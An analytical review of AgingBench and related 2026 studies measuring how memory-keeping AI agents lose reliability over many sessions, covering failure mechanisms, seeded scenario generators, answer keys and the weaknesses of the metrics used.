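# Seeded scenario generators as benchmarks for how AI agents degrade over long use

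## Agents that keep memory across sessions, and why they are tested over time

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools, keep memory and act over many steps. Engineers call everything in the agent except the model its harness: the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that decides what happens next. (Usage varies, and some papers count the model as part of the harness.)

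*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual agent as one that takes a task, reasons, calls tools, returns an answer and then resets, discarding what it learned. The survey defines an agent as persistent if what it stored earlier can affect what it does now, whether or not it runs continuously. Its examples include a coding assistant that remembers a repository's conventions for weeks, a personal assistant that tracks its user's preferences and open commitments, and a support agent that handles one customer's case across many conversations and several human operators.

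A session is one bounded conversation or work period. When it ends, only what the agent stored carries over to the next.

### From conversation to memory and back

A long-running agent needs a memory system, the part of the harness that writes, stores and retrieves information between sessions. Showing the model every earlier conversation each time works only for a while, because a model can read only so much text at once (its context window). *MEMOIR* (2026), which proposes a new memory design, notes that the history of a long-running agent outgrows any practical window.

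A memory system first saves a record of the conversation to a store. Some systems save the conversation word for word, while many have a language model turn it into a summary, a list of facts or a graph of linked items. The store may be a database, a folder of notes or a single running paragraph. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the entries that look most useful, such as the latest ones or those closest in meaning to the question, and adds them to the prompt. A system with a very small store can skip retrieval and include everything. The model then has to use what is in the prompt to answer the question.

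Each step can fail in a different way. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the AgingBench benchmark, gives the example of a user with a dining budget of $309 a month and a travel budget of $450. If the summary records only that the user watches restaurant spending, no later search can recover the $309. If the summary keeps both figures, the search may return the wrong one, or it may return both and the model may pick the wrong one.

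The choice of what to retrieve can also go out of date. Generative Agents, an influential early design, ranks memories by a fixed mix of recency, importance and relevance. *MEMOIR* points out that a memory judged important when it was written can keep its high rank even after later sessions show it is useless.

### Same weights, different behaviour

In the usual design, memory does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) notes that the model starts each query the same, however many interactions the agent has had, and proposes an exception, a method that compiles past sessions into a small add-on to the weights. In the usual design, the harness instead changes the text it gives the model, and the model's answer depends on that text as well as on its weights. An agent can therefore behave quite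 differently in its hundredth session than in its first.

Much of that difference is welcome, because it lets an agent avoid repeating work and adapt to one user without retraining. But stored text can also mislead. Ding and colleagues mention a months-old summary that overrides fresh evidence because it matches the query more strongly.

A test of a newly installed agent cannot detect any of this. Zhu and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, call the decline in reliability that comes with use "aging", by analogy with the buildup of stale indexes in databases and technical debt in software. The model itself does not wear out. They call the wider job of measuring, diagnosing and repairing the decline "agent lifespan engineering", and sort the decline into four mechanisms.

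### Four ways an agent can age

Compression aging is the loss of detail as a memory system writes and rewrites its stored information. The system has to select what to keep before it receives the questions that will depend on it. The project page for AgingBench's *Your Agents Are Aging Too* gives the example of a specification that requires a project to use PostgreSQL 15 unless a named person approves another database in writing. After six sessions of summarising, the memory holds only a phrase like "uses a relational database stack". When the user proposes a different database, the agent approves it and offers to set it up. The reply sounds helpful and doesn't alert the user to the missing rule.

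Independent evidence supports at least the claim that these systems lose information when they write memories. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) tested Mem0 and MemU, two memory systems that rewrite conversations into entries, on increasingly long sessions made by joining shorter ones. Both stored fewer and less informative entries as the sessions grew. Their accuracy on questions, however, varied irregularly from one setting to the next instead of falling smoothly. The experiment lengthened single sessions instead of adding more of them, so it does not show how much more information is lost over months of rewriting.

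In interference aging, similar entries pile up and the agent answers from the wrong one, even though nothing has been lost and no fact has changed. In the project page's example, a software team sets a target in session 6 that automated tests should cover 85% of the code. A report in session 11 records that they now cover 87%. When asked for the target, the agent answers 87%. Benchmark designers deliberately plant such similar entries, called competitors below.

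Revision aging begins when a fact changes. A user with a shellfish allergy explains in session 3 that they can no longer eat squid or octopus either; in session 8 the agent approves an order of calamari. Values that the agent has to work out from a series of updates are harder. Suppose the user with the $309 dining budget spends $87 and then $68. Nobody states the remaining $154 in the conversation. An agent that missed the second expense will report $222, and the same error will carry into every later balance.

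Maintenance aging results from an operator's changes to the agent, such as clearing its logs, compacting its memory or replacing its model. In the example on AgingBench's page, the agent can at first name the best-selling product of 2022 and state how many units it sold (4,892). Two sessions after the operator clears the conversation transcripts, the agent recalls only that several fitness products did well.

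These labels overlap somewhat. The page explains the calamari mistake by saying that the summary kept "shellfish" and dropped the words for squid and octopus, which sounds a lot like compression. In the sales example, the summary had already blurred the product's name before the operator did anything, but the transcripts had hidden the problem. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge part of this overlap. A maintenance event and a bad summary both leave a fact missing from the store, so they question the agent just before and just after the event to tell the two apart. It seems safest to treat the four labels as pressures that a test can apply, any of which may produce the same wrong answer.

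### Fixed datasets, generators and seeds

To measure aging, a tester needs a long history of use and a way to question the agent at several points along it. One option is a fixed curated dataset, a finite set of test items that someone chose or wrote once and everyone reuses unchanged. Two well-known datasets for conversational memory are LoCoMo and LongMemEval. LoCoMo has up to 35 sessions per history. LongMemEval has roughly 30 to 40, by Zhu and colleagues' count, and the tester asks each question only once.

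The other option is a generator, a program that takes a configuration (how many sessions, how many facts, how often the facts change) and produces the whole workload, which is the stream of sessions, events and questions that the agent will face. One generated history is called a timeline. At certain sessions, called checkpoints, the tester freezes the agent's memory and asks the agent questions, called probes. The generator also computes the answer key, which lists the correct answer to each probe at each checkpoint.

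Generators make random choices, and a seed is the number that fixes them. Running the same code and configuration with the same seed gives the same workload. Changing only the seed produces a different workload of the same kind. In AgingBench's lifestyle scenario, for instance, one seed produces a user who has a $309 dining budget and boycotts Walmart. Another seed changes the amounts and shop names but keeps the structure of the user's rules.

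### The two versions of AgingBench

AgingBench is the most detailed attempt so far to use scenario generators to test how agents age. The first version dates from May 2026, and a thoroughly rewritten version with the same title was in circulation by November 2026.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 7 | 6 |
| Models | 14 | 6, from two families |
| Memory systems | 5 policies, plus notes that the agent manages itself | 10 |
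| Sessions per run | 8 to 200 | 50 to 200 |
| Runs | about 400 | about 400 |

Each scenario imitates one kind of long-term use, such as a research assistant that collects papers, a personal assistant, a company's project records, or a software project. The first version tested models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, all of which newer models have since overtaken. It also tested two agent products, Claude Code and OpenHands, on a programming task that the revised version leaves out.

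The range of 8 to 200 sessions makes the first version's runs sound somewhat longer than most of them were. Its main comparison used 8 to 12 sessions, and only a few configurations went much further. The revised version starts at 50 sessions. At around 1,700 to 2,000 words per session, its longest timelines run to about 340,000 to 400,000 words. It also focuses on comparing memory systems rather than models, and it tests a narrower kind of maintenance. The first version cleared histories and recompacted memories, while the revised version replaces the model that maintains the memory and leaves flushes and migrations to future work. The first version samples new values for each seed, whereas the revised version builds its timelines deterministically from a fixed library of content.

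### The case for generators

In the first version, Zhu and colleagues give four reasons for using generators instead of fixed datasets. The argument for generators is only as good as the evidence for each reason.

The first is length. A generator can in principle produce a history of any number of sessions, whereas someone has to write every additional session of a fixed dataset. One result suggests how much this can matter. In the research scenario, GPT-4o kept its memory with a prompt that asked for careful summaries. Runs of 8 and 50 sessions both ended with 73% of the planted keywords intact, but a run of 100 sessions ended with 18%, and one of 200 with 12%. A dataset that stopped at 35 sessions would not have shown this drop. With a cruder summarising prompt, only 18% of the keywords remained after 8 sessions, so a short test would have caught the loss. These results come from one model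 in one scenario. In practice, the number of sessions is also limited, because the revised version's content library lasts for about 240.

Second, a generator can produce different but equivalent workloads on demand. This matters because any single history may happen to suit one system and not another. Testers can adopt a multi-seed protocol, in which they run every system on several independently generated workloads and report the spread along with the average. The first version used this protocol for selected conditions, with three seeds each. However, the workloads may not be equivalent, because two timelines can share a structure and still differ in difficulty. They can also be less independent than they appear. According to the revised version, the same background conversations recur across its timelines.

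The third premise is that a generator lets the tester control difficulty. Its settings, called pressure knobs, each change the amount of one source of difficulty. For example, a tester can hold the model and the memory system fixed, add competitors, and see how the score changes. A tester cannot do this with records of real use, because a user with more projects will usually also have a longer history and more changes of plan. However, a knob may change more than the thing it names. Adding competitors also adds text, which the memory system has to store or summarise.

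Finally, the replies can be graded without a second language model, which many benchmarks use and which makes mistakes of its own. The generator planted the facts and tracked every change to them, so a simple rule can compare each reply with the answer key. Fixed datasets can have answer keys too, but a generator supplies a correct one for every new history and checkpoint with no extra labour. Somebody still has to write the rule and decide, once and in advance, what counts as remembering. In the first version's software scenario, a reply earned full marks for matching 30% of the expected keywords. According to the revised version, a small share of its items and scores is still flawed.

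The four reasons do not include contamination, where a model has seen test material before the test, although it is a common complaint about fixed datasets.

Zhu and colleagues do not claim that their generator reproduces how real people use agents. They accept this limitation because the effect of time is hard to separate from everything else in real usage records. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) treats agent memory in months of software development as a reliability problem, and argues that research on degrading memory has stayed on benchmarks, without a record of what breaks in production. Its main concern is "silent memory death", in which an index or a server stops working while everyone goes on trusting the memory. This failure does not fit neatly into any of the four mechanisms. A generator applies only the pressures its designers thought of, and in this case those did not include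 a server failure.

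## What an aging signal is

An aging signal is a measured change in an agent's reliability that depends on how long the agent has been in use. A tester can't detect aging from one low score, because an agent that answers 40% of questions correctly in session 50 may also have scored 40% in session 1. The tester needs scores from several points in one history and a way to rule out other causes of falling scores.

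### The aging curve

In the first version of AgingBench, the agent starts each session by reading its memory. It then does the session's task and answers probes, and the benchmark scores the replies. Finally, the memory system writes a new memory from the old one and the session's conversation. Zhu and colleagues write this last step as

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t))

where M(t) is the memory at the start of session t, H(t) is the conversation during that session, and U is the rewriting rule. If the memory is a summary, each new summary builds on the previous one, so a detail that drops out once usually stays out. The scores m(0), m(1) and so on, up to the last session N, form the aging curve.

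The score measures different things in different scenarios. In the research scenario, it is the share of planted keywords that survive in the compressed memory. In the lifestyle scenario, it is the share of replies that contain a required value, such as a dollar amount or a name. A low research score doesn't mean that any user received a wrong answer, and a reply can count toward the lifestyle score by mentioning the right amount in the wrong sentence. Comparing the heights of the two curves therefore makes little sense.

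Zhu and colleagues chose a main measure for each scenario partly because it varied over the sessions. In the lifestyle scenario, they rejected the rate at which the agent breaks the user's rules because it stayed near zero for models with safety training. This is a reasonable way to build a sensitive benchmark, but it weakens their finding that scores trend downward in every scenario, because measures that stayed flat were less likely to be chosen.

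A curve can also fall without the agent getting any worse at remembering. In the multi-domain scenario, the score covers facts from all earlier sessions, so the average fact is older at later checkpoints. Across three models, the agents recalled 47% of facts from one session back, about 25% from two to five sessions back, and 15% from eight to ten. Imagine an agent that forgets at exactly these rates throughout its life and learns the same number of facts in each session. After two sessions it would recall about 37% of everything so far. After ten sessions it would recall about 23%, if the ages missing from the data fall in between. The user does get worse answers, but the agent forgets no faster than it did at the start. To detect a change in the agent itself, the tester has to compare facts of the same age at different checkpoints. (This scenario's curve also starts at a perfect 1 by definition,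 because the first session has no earlier facts to ask about.)

### Half-life, slope, hazard and final score

The first version condenses each curve into a few numbers, chiefly these:

- **Half-life** is the first session at which m(t) ≤ 0.5 × m(0), with straight-line interpolation between checkpoints. If the curve never gets that low, the half-life is infinite.
- **Decay slope** is the slope of the straight line that fits the curve best by ordinary least squares: Σ(t − t̄)(m(t) − m̄) / Σ(t − t̄)², where t̄ and m̄ are the average session number and the average score. A negative slope means decline.
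- **Hazard proxy** is the share of sessions in which the score is below a threshold, by default half the starting score.
- **Final score** is simply m(N).

Aging curves need not follow the pattern of radioactive decay that "half-life" suggests, where a quantity keeps halving at regular intervals. With a crude summarising prompt in the research scenario, GPT-4o scored 0.18 after 8 sessions and again after 50. If its score had started near 1 and kept halving at its early rate, it would have been almost zero after 50 sessions.

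Half-life also depends only on when the score first falls to half its starting value. If an agent scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.35, 0.7 and 0.7 in successive sessions, the threshold is 0.4 and the half-life is just under two sessions, even though the agent recovered immediately and ended near its starting score. Because the threshold is relative, an agent that drops from 1.0 to 0.55 has an infinite half-life, while one that drops from 0.3 to 0.15 has a finite one. Neither half-life would help someone who needs to know whether an agent stays above 90% accuracy.

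Infinite values cause more trouble when half-lives are averaged. In the first version's main comparison, GPT-4o and the open model gpt-oss-120B both had infinite half-lives in the research scenario with the careful prompt, meaning only that their curves had not halved within the run's 8 to 12 sessions. GPT-4o with that prompt ended a 100-session run at 0.18, so its true half-life is almost certainly finite. When only some of a system's repeated runs gave infinity, Zhu and colleagues averaged the others, which excludes the runs in which memory lasted longest. A system with half-lives of 6, infinity and infinity gets an average of 6, and so looks worse than a system that halved at session 7 every time. Reporting how many runs had not halved by the end would be more informative.

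This also makes one of the project's headline numbers hard to interpret. On the project page, Zhu and colleagues report that changing the memory policy alone makes half-lives vary by a factor of 4.5, more than any change of model does. But the finite half-lives in the paper's main table only range from 4.9 to 7.9 sessions. The factor must come from other runs, or from replacing infinite half-lives with a finite number.

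The hazard proxy is a count of bad sessions. It differs from a hazard in survival statistics, which is the chance of failing now, given no failure so far. With the default threshold, the proxy is zero whenever the half-life is infinite. If the curve halves once and stays down, the proxy mostly repeats the information in the half-life, so it is useful mainly for curves that cross the threshold several times.

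Scores near the floor make every measure of decline hard to interpret. One small DeepSeek model finished the multi-domain scenario with a recall of 0.08 and showed no change after the tester cleared its history. Zhu and colleagues flag this result because the agent had so little recall left to lose that a stable score doesn't show robustness. Percentages can also exaggerate a decline when scores are low. AgingBench's *Reference & methodology*, the project's documentation, describes a final recall of 0.083, against 0.250 in a control run, as "67% worse", although the absolute difference is 17 percentage points.

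### The same memory over 8 sessions and over 200

Decay slope has its own problem, which is clear in the first version's longest runs. These runs all used GPT-4o in the research scenario, with either a crude ("lossy") summarising prompt or the careful one.

| Sessions | Lossy: slope per session | Lossy: final score | Careful: slope per session | Careful: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.104 | 0.18 | −0.027 | 0.73 |
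| 50 | −0.007 | 0.18 | −0.004 | 0.73 |
| 100 | −0.004 | 0.06 | −0.005 | 0.18 |
| 200 | −0.001 | 0.06 | −0.002 | 0.12 |

With the lossy prompt, decline appears to be about a hundred times slower over 200 sessions than over 8, yet the final score is lower. The decline looks slower because a straight line fits these curves badly. For example, if a hypothetical curve falls steadily from 1 to 0.2 over the first 8 sessions and then stays flat, a line fitted to those 8 sessions has a slope of −0.1. A line fitted to the same curve over 200 sessions has a slope of about −0.0005, because the long flat stretch dominates the fit.

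Ranking two memories by slope can even put them in the wrong order. At 100 sessions, the careful prompt has the steeper decline because it had more left to lose, yet its final score is three times as high. Slopes are therefore comparable only between runs of the same length, and even then only alongside the starting and final scores. The final scores in the table are also rather coarse. Scores of 0.06, 0.12 and 0.18 match one, two and three keywords out of 17, so some of the differences may be due to a single keyword.

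### The revised version's four losses

Instead of summarising the shape of one curve, the revised version of AgingBench reports a separate loss for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Loss | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Facts missing from memory | 1 − (facts found in memory ÷ facts checked), at the last checkpoint |
| Interference | Accuracy drop on stored facts | Earlier accuracy − accuracy at the last checkpoint, counting only facts still in memory |
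| Revision | Stale-answer rate | Answers giving an outdated value ÷ answers about changed facts, at the last checkpoint |
| Maintenance | Extra loss after an event | Loss in the run with the event − loss over the same sessions in a paired run without it |

The maintenance loss, which separates an event's effect from ordinary decline, has the clearest logic. Suppose accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.50 around an event, but only from 0.70 to 0.62 in a paired run without it. Ordinary decline accounts for 0.08 of the 0.20 drop, and the event accounts for the other 0.12. The first version also defines a paired comparison, but the changes in its main results are differences between scores just before and just after the event, so they include ordinary decline.

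The compression and revision losses measure performance at a single checkpoint, so neither is an aging signal by itself. If a memory system never stores a third of the facts it hears, its compression loss is about 0.33 at session 50, but it would have been about 0.33 at session 5 too. Comparing the loss with its value at an early checkpoint would show whether the memory got worse with use.

The accuracy drop on stored facts has a subtler weakness, because the set of stored facts changes over time. A memory that discards its confusing entries and keeps the distinctive ones could show no drop, or even a gain. The test for whether a fact is in memory is a string match, which can also be wrong. It will miss $309 if the memory contains "just over three hundred dollars", and a search for the bare number will wrongly count the fact as stored if the memory contains "room 309". An agent that remembers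 nothing has a low stale-answer rate, since "I don't know" is not an outdated value. Such an agent also scores well on the first version's "forget accuracy", the share of sessions in which the agent avoids citing a retracted fact. All of these losses need to be read alongside overall accuracy.

For values the agent must derive, such as the remaining dining budget, the first version also uses accumulator error, the absolute difference between the agent's figure and the correct one. In one run, a small Llama model kept reporting $893 for nine sessions while the correct figure fell to $76, so the final error was $817. This measure has no upper limit and depends on the size of the amounts the seed produced. It can also shrink by chance, even briefly to zero, if the correct balance moves toward a wrong figure that the agent keeps repeating.

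### Still stored, but not answered

The revised version tracks one planted fact, a brand called VelvetEssence, through ten checkpoints in two memories. Whether the fact was still stored did not always match whether the agent answered correctly, so a tester who only searched the memory for the name would misjudge how well the agent could answer.

The same gap was large in the first version's programming scenario, where Claude Code and OpenHands kept their own notes in files. All seven combinations of model and product scored between 0.77 and 0.85 for what they had preserved in their files, but final recall ranged from 0.15 for GPT-4o-mini in OpenHands to 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. When Zhu and colleagues told one of the agents, running Claude Opus 4.7, to make at least two file reads before each answer, its mean recall rose from 0.68 to 0.91, so much of what had looked like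 forgetting was a failure to check the notes.

The revised version's accuracy figures at session 50 show that the result can depend strongly on which model reads the memory. "Full context" means giving the model the whole history, and "simple retrieval" means giving it selected entries.

| Fact accuracy at session 50 | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Simple retrieval | 0.58 | 0.62 |

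Keeping everything works very badly with the older model but easily beats retrieval with the newer one. Retrieval barely improves with the newer model, probably because no model can use an entry that the search failed to return. An aging measurement therefore applies to a combination of model and memory system, and neither memory system can be said to age less regardless of the model.

### Decline with context length

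It is also unclear whether gpt-4o-mini's full-context result of 0.08 reflects aging. Fifty sessions come to between 85,000 and 100,000 words, about as much as the model can read at once, so it may have failed more because the prompt was long than because it covered fifty sessions.

Long-context benchmarks such as RULER and LongBench test how well a model handles long input by giving it one long text and asking about it. Zhu and colleagues say their tests differ because the agent no longer has the earlier conversations, so a larger context window cannot bring back a lost detail. This distinction works well for agents that keep only summaries of past sessions. It works less well for agents that keep the full history in context, because every new session lengthens the prompt, and decline from use then coincides with decline from length. A tester could separate the two by placing the same facts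 in a single session and padding it with irrelevant text to the length of fifty sessions. If accuracy is as low as it was after fifty real sessions, length alone is enough to explain the result.

The distinction matters when choosing a repair. A model with a larger context window can fix the first problem, but it won't restore the $309 that a summary dropped. The distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to keep using an agent, since the answers get worse either way.

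### Decline with the number of steps in one task

Agents also fail more often on longer tasks, even when they start with no history. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, independently of the others, it completes a task of H steps with probability r^H. This probability falls to one half at H = ln 2 ÷ (−ln r), which is about 13.5 steps when r = 0.95. *Agent economics*, a forum post that builds on Toby Ord's analysis of agent reliability, calls this task length a "half-life", whereas AgingBench uses the term for a length of service.

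Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured the decline over steps with nine models and 10,664 attempts at synthetic tasks. A program checked every result exactly. In three of the four task types the agent received a series of operations: keeping several account balances, following a variable through reassignments, or editing a short string. In the fourth, the agent had to walk along a hidden chain by inspecting one node after another, and each node revealed only the next one, so it could not plan ahead. Success on this fourth task fell steeply:

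| Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Seven of the nine models scored perfectly at two steps, and none exceeded 0.33 at sixteen. These models are well behind current ones, so their exact breaking points matter little now. The scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts per score and may explain why a few scores rise as the number of steps grows.

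Mittal concludes that success follows r^H, where r is the success rate per step and H is the number of steps. This curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Success on the chain task seems to fall more steeply. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.67 at eight steps, which implies an r of about 0.95 and predicts scores of 0.82 at four steps and 0.45 at sixteen, but it scored 1.00 and 0.27. Mittal also found that, because agents seldom recovered from an error, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long attempts to 0.44 in the last third, which a constant r cannot describe.

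More seriously, the study's projections do not follow from the average r it reports. From an average of 0.61, Mittal projects a success rate of 0.42 on tasks of eight steps and 0.24 on tasks of a hundred, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 0.02. The published figures might be averages of separate projections, some for models and tasks that hardly ever fail.

The comparison of contexts bears more directly on aging. Mittal gave agents the same operations turn by turn with the full history, turn by turn with a shortened history, and all at once in a single prompt. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history, 50% with the shortened one and 33% with the single prompt. The full-history and single-prompt results are statistically indistinguishable. Mittal infers that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. I would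 not go that far, because shortening the history also removes information, and a prompt with 32 short operations is not very long.

 The shortened history is in effect a small memory system that discards things, and its steeper decline resembles compression aging squeezed into one task.

Later probes in an aging test can require longer calculations as well as recall of older memories. To state the remaining budget, a full-context agent has to combine three numbers after two purchases and eleven after ten. In one of AgingBench's runs, a small DeepSeek model received the complete, uncompressed history and still missed the correct balance by about $125 on average, so lost memory cannot fully explain the error. Keeping the number of steps per probe constant across checkpoints avoids confusing the two effects.

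### A change of model by the provider

Many agents call a model over the internet, and the company that runs the model can replace or adjust it at any time. If this makes answers worse, the decline is not aging. It should appear suddenly on a particular date and affect new and old agents alike, whereas aging should affect an agent with a long history more than a new one. To check, a tester can give a newly installed agent the relevant facts and ask it the same questions on the same day. If it also does worse than earlier new agents did, the tester should suspect the model.

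AgingBench reduces this risk in its tests of agent products by fixing the product's version and turning off automatic updates. When the tester deliberately changes the model, AgingBench treats the swap as a lifecycle event and distinguishes a jump in the score around it from a gradual decline in the surrounding sessions. The swap can still interact with age because the new model inherits the old one's notes.

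The separation is harder in records of real use, which AgingBench's software can also analyse. It also looks for model swaps in these records, but it reports a half-life only if they show which tasks succeeded. Without that information, it first looks for requests that the user made more than once and compares the agent's tool use and wording the first and last times. The resulting number measures drift in behaviour, which would also occur if the agent had learned a quicker way to do the job.

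## How a seeded generator builds a test history

A generator first decides what is true of an imaginary user or project, and from which session each fact holds. It then produces the conversations that mention those facts. Because the facts are set before the text is written, the program can compute the right answer to any of its questions at any point in the history. Records of real use seldom include an answer key, so an analyst has to work out afterwards what the agent should have known.

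### The graph of facts

Both versions of AgingBench store the facts in a directed acyclic graph, a set of items joined by one-way links that never form a loop. The program finds answers by following links, and a loop could keep it going forever. In the revised version, a fact consists of a subject, a relation and a value, such as "user, monthly dining budget, $309". The graph also records the number of the session in which the fact is stated.

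When a fact changes, a version chain links the old value to the new one. AgingBench's *Docs* describe a clothing budget that starts at $1,000 in session 1, becomes $893 in session 3 and drops to $760 in session 5. The program keeps all three values because it needs the $893 to grade an answer from session 4 and the $1,000 to tell an outdated answer in session 5 from an invented one. Some facts are withdrawn without a replacement. In the multi-domain scenario, a message says that an earlier finding about a reviewer, IngridM68, is now invalid, and the agent should stop citing it.

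Dependency links connect a question to every fact that its answer requires. In one task from the first version's research scenario, the agent must compare latency results from sessions 1 and 2. The graph links the task to both results, and an agent that has kept only one of them cannot make the comparison. A link can also join two facts, as when something the user says in session 2 refers to something from session 0. The agent then has to find both, and the older one has had more time to drop out of a summary.

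The generator attaches competitors to questions too. In the first version, these are pairs with similar wording, such as John Smith and John Smyth, or projects named Alpha and Alfa. The revised version uses a wider range of competitors. For a question about the user's dining budget, the competitor might be a colleague's dining budget or a chat about restaurants that mentions no budget.

In the revised version, Zhu and colleagues use this graph to generate four families of probes:

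| Probe | What the agent has to give | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | One stated fact | Competitors in later sessions |
| Compose | A fact it can reach only through another fact | A similar chain that starts from someone or something else |
| Update | The current value of a fact that has changed | The outdated values |
| Count | A figure over a group of facts | Items that almost belong to the group, and talk on the same topic |

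An agent that always trusted its most recent matching entry would do well on Update and badly on Lookup, where the competing entries come after the right answer. Update probes have controls, which are questions of the same form about facts that never changed. If a system fails the controls just as often, the changes are not causing its errors. The controls also penalise an agent that assumes every old value is obsolete.

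### Sampling values into templates

For the first version, Zhu and colleagues wrote templates by hand. The templates set out the kinds of rules a user can have, the forms that questions take and the topics they belong to. The seed settles the rest, including the amounts, the names, which facts change and which ones resemble each other. In outline, the program does this:

```
start the random numbers from the seed
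fill the user-profile template with sampled values
for each session:
    add new facts to the graph
    replace or retract some earlier facts
    add facts that resemble other facts
    write the session's text and tasks from templates
    for each question, look up the answer in the graph
```

For example, the template behind the user with the $309 dining budget also produces a user who has a $173 budget and boycotts Amazon. The configuration sets rates such as the share of facts that change in each session.

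Sampling takes almost no effort and can continue for as many sessions as the tester likes, but an agent may have to answer questions that no person has read. Separate draws can combine strangely, as in a task where the user asks whether to sign up for Netflix at $301 a month.

A badly worded template does more damage, because it can recur under every seed. One session in the research scenario gives several measurements for a "CDN Layer", the part of a website that serves copies of its content from nearby servers. Latency fell from 207 to 201 milliseconds, throughput rose to 45,796 requests per second, the cache hit rate was 66.3%, and memory use fell from 9.3 to 5.9 gigabytes. The probe question is "What specific metric was reported for CDN Layer?", and the answer key lists 66.3% and 201. An agent that replies with the throughput gets no credit, even though it remembered correctly.

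According to the project's code repository, VITA-Group's *AgingBench* (2026), the first release uses the generator only if the tester switches it on. Otherwise, it runs a curated dataset with a fixed number of sessions. Two people can therefore test agents on the same scenario with different kinds of material, so the setting is worth reporting along with the score.

### Building timelines from a frozen library

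The revised version moves the writing to an earlier stage. With help from a language model, Zhu and colleagues first built a library of prewritten content units for each scenario, from which the timelines draw their facts, changes and competitors. They repaired the library based on an audit of individual items, then froze it. An ordinary program does everything after that, and the same configuration produces byte-identical timelines.

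```
once:
    draft content units with help from a language model
    audit the items, repair the faulty ones, freeze the library

for each timeline:
    take units that no other timeline uses
    assign every fact, update and competitor to a session
    insert each one into that session's background conversation
    for each checkpoint and question:
        compute the answer from what the earlier sessions contain
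```

No two timelines share a unit, so a flawed unit can spoil questions in only one timeline, whereas a flawed template can spoil them under every seed. But the supply of units is limited, so making much longer histories, or many more of them, requires writing and auditing new units.

Much of the difficulty comes from the schedule. For a Lookup probe, the program places the competitors in later sessions than the fact itself, so the question can stay the same at every checkpoint while the number of wrong answers in the history grows.

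The program inserts each fact into a background conversation on the scenario's subject, as one more exchange between user and assistant, so nothing marks it as test material. The research scenario in the first version has less irrelevant text to search through, because each session contains a batch of technical findings and much of the text could be tested.

Insertion can also create conflicting answers. A background conversation about eating out might mention a restaurant budget, and the history would then contain two answers where the graph has one. Checking each unit separately would not reveal the conflict, because it arises only when the program combines the two texts.

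Once the timeline is complete, the tester gives the agent the sessions in order. The tester freezes the agent's memory at each checkpoint, so a question about the budget at session 8 does not remind the agent of it for session 50. The revised version draws each aging curve from a fixed set of questions, so that changing the questions cannot affect its shape.

### Looking up the right answer

The answer key for the revised version comes from a short calculation on the graph:

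```
answer(question, checkpoint):
    known = everything written before the checkpoint
    Lookup:   return the value of the fact
    Compose:  follow the chain of facts to the required step
    Update:   return the latest value in known
    Count:    combine all members of the group in known
```

The first version handles running totals in a similar way, with a structure it calls an accumulator. For the $309 dining budget, the graph holds the starting amount and the two later expenses, and the program adds up whatever has happened so far:

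| After session | New entry | Correct balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $309 | $309 |
| 1 | −$87 | $222 |
| 2 | −$68 | $154 |

In session 4 the tester asks for the exact remaining budget. That figure doesn't appear in any session, so the agent needs all three numbers or a balance it has kept up to date.

Wrong answers can help identify an agent's mistake because the program generates every number used to calculate the right one. An answer of $222 suggests that the agent missed the second expense, $241 that it missed the first, and $309 that it missed both. In session 5 the generator adds a competing figure, a travel budget of $450, and an agent that subtracts the expenses from that budget will get $295. A wrong answer can have more than one explanation. The balance was $222 after session 1, so an agent that gives this figure may have lost the second expense, or it may have saved the earlier balance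 and never updated it. Another seed could make the two expenses equal, and then the answer would not show which one was missing.

The first version's generator also writes a machine-readable tag next to such amounts. Zhu and colleagues used the tags to test a repair, in which a small program reads them, keeps the exact balance and puts it at the top of the agent's memory. With gpt-4o-mini and the careful summarising prompt, the average error over 20 sessions fell from 239 to 117 (in dollars, for a budget). Real users do not tag their expenses, so the experiment measures how much an accurate ledger helps but does not test whether an agent could build one. Oddly, much of the error remained even with the correct balance in the prompt. The model may have failed to use the ledger, or the scoring rule may have taken the wrong number from the reply.

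When the user states a fact outright, the difficulty comes from how many times it changes. In the revised version, one version chain gives a coworking space 40 successive names, so the same question has different correct answers at sessions 8, 100 and 200.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a new name appears every five sessions, starting in session 1. The graph then gives these answers:

| Checkpoint | Current name | Previous name | Number of changes |
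|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2nd | 1st | 1 |
| 100 | 20th | 19th | 19 |
| 200 | 40th | 39th | 39 |

The last two columns are examples of what Zhu and colleagues call derived state, which the agent has to work out from the history of updates. A memory system that overwrites the old name with each update could answer the first question perfectly but would have no basis for answering the other two.

By session 200, a system that keeps everything holds 40 entries that match a search for the coworking space, and 39 of them are out of date. If it retrieved ten of them without regard to date, the current name would be among them a quarter of the time. The chain of names also lets the tester classify errors. If the system answers with the second name at session 200, the answer counts as outdated because it was correct at session 8. A name that appears nowhere in the chain was never correct, so that error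 must have another source.

### Scoring by rule

A language model used as a judge makes mistakes and can score the same reply differently on different days. Its provider can also replace it, which makes old and new results impossible to compare. AgingBench instead uses fixed rules, which give the same reply the same score every time, cost almost nothing to run, and let anyone see why a reply got its score. Fluency doesn't raise the score, which is useful in a test of aging because Zhu and colleagues found that replies in the lifestyle scenario kept their usual form after the values behind them were lost.

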